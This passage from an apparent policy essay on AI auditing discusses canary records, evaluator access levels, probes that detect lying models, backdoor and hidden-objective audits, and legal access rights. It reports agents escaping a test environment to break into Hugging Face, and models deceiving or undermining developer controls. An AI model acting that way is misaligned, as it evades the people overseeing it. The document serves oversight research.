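Planted records let an auditor measure leakage without exposing anyone. The company adds invented patients to the data before training, and the auditor tries to recover their details. Rashid and colleagues use a measure called exposure, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, to score tests of this kind:

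exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

N is the number of values a planted secret could have had, and the rank is its position when the auditor sorts all of them from most to least likely under the model. For a six-digit number, N is a million. If the real number ranks first, the exposure is about 20 bits, and the auditor's first guess would be right. If it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1 bit, which is about what an auditor would expect from a model that had never seen the number.

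The company could test its unlearning method on the same invented patients, by deleting some of them and asking the auditor to recover their details. This only works if the company plants them before training. A dishonest company could also remove the invented patients more thoroughly than the real ones, unless the auditor chose them and kept their identities secret. And a random number may be easier or harder to memorise than a patient's account of an illness, so the results would indicate how much the training method tends to leak, but would not establish whether someone could extract a particular patient's message.

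## What access should an audit regime grant?

The right level of access depends on the audit. An auditor can measure whether a medical chatbot gives women worse advice by sending it enough questions, but no amount of access to the model will show whether patients agreed to the use of their messages in training. For a model trained on sensitive data, it is probably most useful to let auditors work with the weights on the developer's premises and run controlled searches of the training data. European law gives some regulators similar powers, but independent auditors mostly get only the access that developers agree to give.

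### Access without release

In 2022, Shevlane proposed structured access as a middle option between publishing a model and keeping it closed. The developer keeps the weights and controls which outsiders can use the model and what they can do with it. An ordinary chat service is the simplest case, since its customers can send messages but cannot copy the model or switch off its filters.

Limits that suit customers may be too tight for researchers. Bucknall and Trager (2023) found that the access researchers need depends on the type of research. Studying flattery may require only the model's replies, while studying how fine-tuning weakens safeguards requires the ability to fine-tune the model. A developer can offer both kinds of access through a special interface without letting anyone download the weights.

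Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and can't tell from a bad reply what caused it. Gradients can direct the search towards inputs that make the model fail, and activations can help explain the failure.

The experiments on hidden behaviour support a narrower version of this argument. Comparing a narrowly fine-tuned model with its base model helped auditors a great deal, but other white-box tools often did no better than prompting when auditors controlled the raw input, and a chat service may not allow that control. A rule that lists what an auditor may do, such as fine-tune the model or write text in the user's place, would therefore be more useful than one that grants "white-box access".

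Charnock and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. Their lowest level, AL1, combines black-box access with minimal information. AL2 combines grey-box access, which includes some internal details such as token probabilities, with substantial information. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. But access and information do not always come together, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access but usually very little information about its training data.

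Limited time and scope can constrain an audit as much as limited technical access. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They were limited to seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model comes too late to catch such problems, which arise while the developer is still training the model or using it internally.

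### Why developers resist

The risk of theft is a strong argument against sending the weights to an auditor's office, but a weaker one against letting the auditor use them on the developer's own machines. Black-box access has risks too. Goyal and colleagues cite published attacks that used only an ordinary interface to infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data or distil its skills.

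Trade secrets are a second objection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive facts that the company cannot publish, but it presents this as a reason to give evaluators deep access, so that they can report their conclusions to the public without revealing the secrets. The objection is harder to answer when the secret belongs to someone else. For example, a hospital that licensed its records to an AI company may have forbidden the company to show them to anyone.

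Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train the next version of its chatbot to answer them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, consider cryptography and special hardware as possible ways to protect both sides at once.

### Where deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues measured what an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They varied three resources: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and the size of a small neural network, called a probe, that carries out the audit. They use "data" to mean the queries and the model's responses, not the training data. Their deepest level of access gives the probe the model's activations but not its weights, so the auditor cannot compute gradients, fine-tune the model, or compare its weights with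 those of its base model.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | average of f(x) in group 1 − average of f(x) in group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them learns little more about it from the internals.

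Access mattered much more in a task where the developer cheats. The auditor sends an input x, and the developer secretly returns the model's response to a similar input that gets the opposite decision. With only the decision as input, the probe could not distinguish honest responses from false ones, and its AUC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries. Including the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, possibly because it retains details of the input that later layers lose. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries made little difference.

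An auditor with the weights could catch this kind of cheating without a probe, by running x through the model and comparing the results. The auditor would still need to check that the developer had supplied the deployed model's weights.

In the last task, the probe had to detect when four language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion weights, lied about whether statements were true or false. The models were sometimes instructed to deceive. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by an average of 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached an AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

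These scores fell sharply on unfamiliar kinds of lie. With the most transcripts and full access, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used to train the probe but 0.67 on others. In one test, models under pressure from a harmful request chose a different answer from their usual one. Probes trained on 3,000 transcripts did no better than chance on these lies, and deeper access tended to make the probes worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes had learned details specific to the kind of lie they were trained on.

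One proposal is that auditors and developers could trade one resource for another, for example by auditors accepting shallower access in return for more queries. This seems reasonable for fairness, but fixing an exchange rate in law would be risky. With only the text of the replies, the AUC was 0.91 for one language model and 0.78 for another, so a rule based on the first would have given auditors of the second too little access.

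### Auditing a clinical model without its weights

Hospitals often receive prediction models without the data used to train them. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, could audit such models. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict which would die within a month. In some networks they planted an artificial relationship, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes 6.

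When Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights it became unreliable, and found one type of relationship in only one of three attempts. The researchers then let Astra run code, which could use the weights in some runs and could only ask for the network's predictions in others. Astra found the relationship in all 39 of these runs, including the 12 without the weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

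Another network was trained on faulty records. Liu and Yang lowered the recorded risk of death for women farmers over 65, about 4 per cent of the patients, to imitate deaths that hospitals miss when families take patients home to die. The network's predicted odds of death for this group were about a fifth of those from a network trained on accurate records. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs. It did not need the weights or the training data to do this, but it could not have learned from the predictions alone whether the records were wrong or these women really did survive more often.

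Astra succeeded in large part because the problem was small. The networks had at most 20 inputs, and the prompt explained what each one meant, so Astra could vary them systematically. A conventional program did about as well as the weaker language models in the audit. Nobody can test every possible message to a chatbot this way, and an error that affects 4 per cent of patients is far easier to find than one that appears only after a secret phrase. But a hospital that can freely query a small clinical model may not need its weights.

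### What evaluators can see now

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Six METR staff have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions but can require some redactions.

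Employee-like access may not include the weights or the training data, since a company might restrict both to a few employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training and speak directly to staff, but says that no standards yet exist for what information evaluators should receive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers. The same reason would apply to a list of training datasets, so an auditor who found a problem in the data might be able to publish the finding but not the evidence for it.

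OpenAI has been more specific about access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, which includes model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. Each assessor gets only what it and OpenAI agree its work requires.

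Apollo Research will see selected checkpoints and relevant training data, partly to find out whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' controls. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and may explain publicly how its access limited the work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will analyse model internals. METR will be able to sample outputs from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and read records of what the model did during training.

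OpenAI's programme covers internals, some training data and checkpoints, although sampling from a checkpoint is not the same as holding its weights. The training data is meant to help the assessors study the models' behaviour, and none of these projects involves searching the pretraining data for a novelist's book or a patient's letter. OpenAI tells the public even less. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it zero on whether it names its main sources of public training data.

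NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes critics who say the programme falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees with part of the criticism. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks with a handful of models and states that this is not comparable to an employee's access. The programme still gives outsiders more access than they used to get. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how it previously gave testers early checkpoints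 and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and colleagues, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It recommends that developers start with alignment, monitoring of the AI agents they use internally, and security controls on those agents. An audit of training data would need a separate agreement.

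### What the law provides

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows it to request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights, but "other technical means" seems broad enough to include them. Developers must also document where their training data came from and how they selected and filtered it, and give these records to the Commission on request. Under the Act's timetable, the developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them in August 2026. A developer that refuses access to a model risks a fine of up to 3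 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template, developers must name large public datasets and the most heavily used websites, but can give much less detail about licensed and private data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. An auditor can use the summary as a list of suspected sources to test, but can't use it to determine whether a particular letter was in the data.

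The company with the medical chatbot might not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Fine-tuning on 50,000 conversations would use far less.

Other rules would give regulators more access to the chatbot's data. If it counted as a high-risk medical device, the AI Act would entitle market surveillance authorities to full access to its training, validation and test data where they need it for their work. Those rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028. The GDPR already lets data protection authorities obtain any personal data and information they need from a company. Independent auditors have none of these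 powers unless a regulator appoints them.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an audit or entitle anyone outside the company to see weights or training data. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the law's narrow duty to report incidents, because the law defines critical safety incidents in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require audits of frontier developers.

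### Matching access to the question

The table gives the least access with which an auditor could answer some typical questions about the medical chatbot.

| Subject | Question | Least access that can answer it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Did the patients agree to this use of their messages? | Records of sources and consent | The records may be false |
| Mixture | What share of the patients were women? | Black-box access for a rough estimate, or a count from the dataset for an exact one | Later training may have changed what the chatbot writes |
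| Personal data | Was a particular letter in the training data? | A search of the data | The company may have left documents out |
| Personal data | Can someone extract the letter? | The letter and token probabilities, which the weights provide | A better attack may appear later |
| Fairness | Do women get worse advice than men with the same symptoms? | Black-box access and many paired questions | The answers do not explain the cause |
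| Backdoors | Does a secret phrase change the advice? | The weights, preferably with the base model and a search of the data | A clean result does not rule out a backdoor |
| Hidden aims | Does the chatbot favour one company's drugs? | Black-box access with control of the raw input, or the weights and base model if that fails | The preference may leave only a faint trace |

Black-box access would sometimes be enough to find a hidden objective, but an auditor cannot know in advance when it will be. In the 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only black-box access missed. It would therefore make sense for a regime to let auditors start with black-box access and request more when they can explain why they need it.

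### Three ways to arrange an audit

If the auditor works with the weights on the developer's premises, it can run every test the weights allow, including an open-ended search for hidden aims, although the developer may be able to watch. The auditor also has to confirm that these are the weights of the deployed model, for example by checking that the model it is testing and the deployed one give nearly the same answers to a few hundred random prompts. Neither the tests nor this check would show where the training data came from.

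A controlled search of the training data would fill part of that gap. The company would load its dataset onto the same machines, and the auditor could look for a phrase, find near-copies of a letter or count the conversations from each source, but could not take the dataset away. An ordinary computer could search 50,000 conversations. Pretraining data needs a very large index, like the one Barmina and colleagues built for OLMo 3, but the company would have to build it only once for each dataset.

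The auditor can also use the weights to find gaps in the search. Suppose the auditor extracts 50 long passages from the chatbot and the search finds 49 of them. The missing passage may have come from the base model's pretraining data, or the company may have left out part of its own dataset. The auditor could still overlook missing documents that the model has not memorised, so if deliberate cheating is expected, the regime would also need something like proof-of-training-data.

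In the third arrangement, the developer runs the tests and the auditor checks a sample of the results. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how much checking is necessary. Suppose the developer claims that 97 per cent of the chatbot's answers are safe, and the auditor wants to detect an exaggeration of one percentage point. An auditor working alone would need to grade roughly 10,000 answers, since the number needed is proportional to 1/g², where g is the size of the error to detect.

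With the company's help, the number of answers the auditor has to grade grows only with 1/g. The auditor picks 10,000 questions, and the company reports a grade for the chatbot's answer to each. To exaggerate the total by one percentage point, the company would have to falsify at least 1 per cent of the grades. The auditor then puts a random 300 of the questions to the chatbot and grades the answers. If 1 per cent of the company's grades are false, the probability that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

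This assumes that the auditor and the company would grade the same answer the same way. Doctors sometimes disagree about what is safe, and Couteau and colleagues show that honest disagreement makes exaggeration harder to detect. If the average disagreement is κ, their protocol in effect has to detect an error of g − 2κ instead of g. If the graders disagreed about 2 per cent of answers, an auditor looking for an exaggeration of five percentage points would in effect have to detect an error of one point. If they disagreed about 3 per cent, the protocol's guarantee would no longer hold.

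Developer-run tests take little work to check, so many independent auditors could verify the same claim. They work for averages such as accuracy or a fairness gap, but they would miss a backdoor that affects one message in a million, because it hardly changes any average. A regulator could rely on these tests for routine claims, and require access to the weights and a search of the training data after a complaint or an incident, or whenever a model was trained on medical records.

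Under any arrangement, auditors should be free to report what access they asked for and did not get. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI gives Transluce this right. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected the conclusions.
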